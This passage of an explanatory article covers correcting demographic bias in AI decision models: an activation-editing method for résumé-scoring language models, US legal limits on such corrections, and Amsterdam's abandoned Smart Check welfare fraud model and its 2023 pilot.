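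They then edited the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text:

1. Feed the model matched examples that differ in race or sex, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find a direction, u, that represents the difference.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

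The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only sign of the candidate's race, although the researchers had found the direction using more explicit signals. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on models that anyone can download. Customers of GPT-4o or Claude can't apply it to those models. Karvonen and Marks cite a less successful 2025 experiment by Nguyen and Tan, in which a related edit removed about half the bias but carried over poorly to differently worded prompts.

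Both kinds of correction are designed to reduce disparate treatment, so they may not narrow a gap caused by a neutral criterion such as career breaks.

### When a correction is itself discrimination

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. If a court treats the hiring model as a test, setting separate cutoffs for men and women in order to recommend 276 men and 184 women is illegal, even if the aim is to correct a disparity.

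*Ricci v. DeStefano* restricts what an employer can do after it sees the results. An employer that scores 1,000 applicants and then rescores them with another model because of a demographic gap is in a similar position to New Haven when it discarded its promotion exam.

Choosing a model before anyone applies is easier to defend, because no applicant has earned a result that the employer then takes away and the model applies the same rule to everyone. *Ricci* allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Black and colleagues add that a developer comparing models isn't deciding any individual's case on the basis of race, unlike the college admissions officers whose use of race the Supreme Court rejected in 2023. They acknowledge that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns.

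The objection, in line with the Office of Legal Counsel's view, is that the developer still chooses the model because of its effect on racial groups or on men and women. A long enough search can also produce much the same result as separate cutoffs, as the last two rows of the table show. A participant in the lending interviews similarly worried that modelers who could run a bias check 150 times would have a "backhanded way" of using demographic data. The participant's company limits the number of runs.

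This objection is weak when the company has an independent reason for the change, such as replacing ratings it knows to be wrong. It is stronger when the candidate models differ only in their random seed, because the disparity is then the only reason to prefer one. But the company also has no business reason to keep the original seed, and the third step of the disparate impact test is whether it refused an equally good alternative.

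### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a model and then tested the result on real people. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and in 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do this. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes, so flagging someone wrongly could do real harm. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of applications with errors.

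Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out sex, nationality and age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and acknowledged that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

Tests of the original model gave these results:

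| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 18% | 14% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 44% | 26% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33% | 40% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By the last measure, however, Dutch applicants fared worse.

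The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which companies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the others, it did the reverse. The model then wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city hadn't included in its bias checks.

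Several official bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, asked the city to stop it. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. The bias had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the two accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during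 the pilot.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably occurred because the model's cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the cutoff.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights had balanced the results for one set of past applicants, and the new applicants may have been different. With so few cases, some of the reversal could also be due to chance.

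The project manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But the team couldn't say with confidence that the model wasn't discriminating, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

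Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers. Both their decisions and the corrected model's had shown bias against women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
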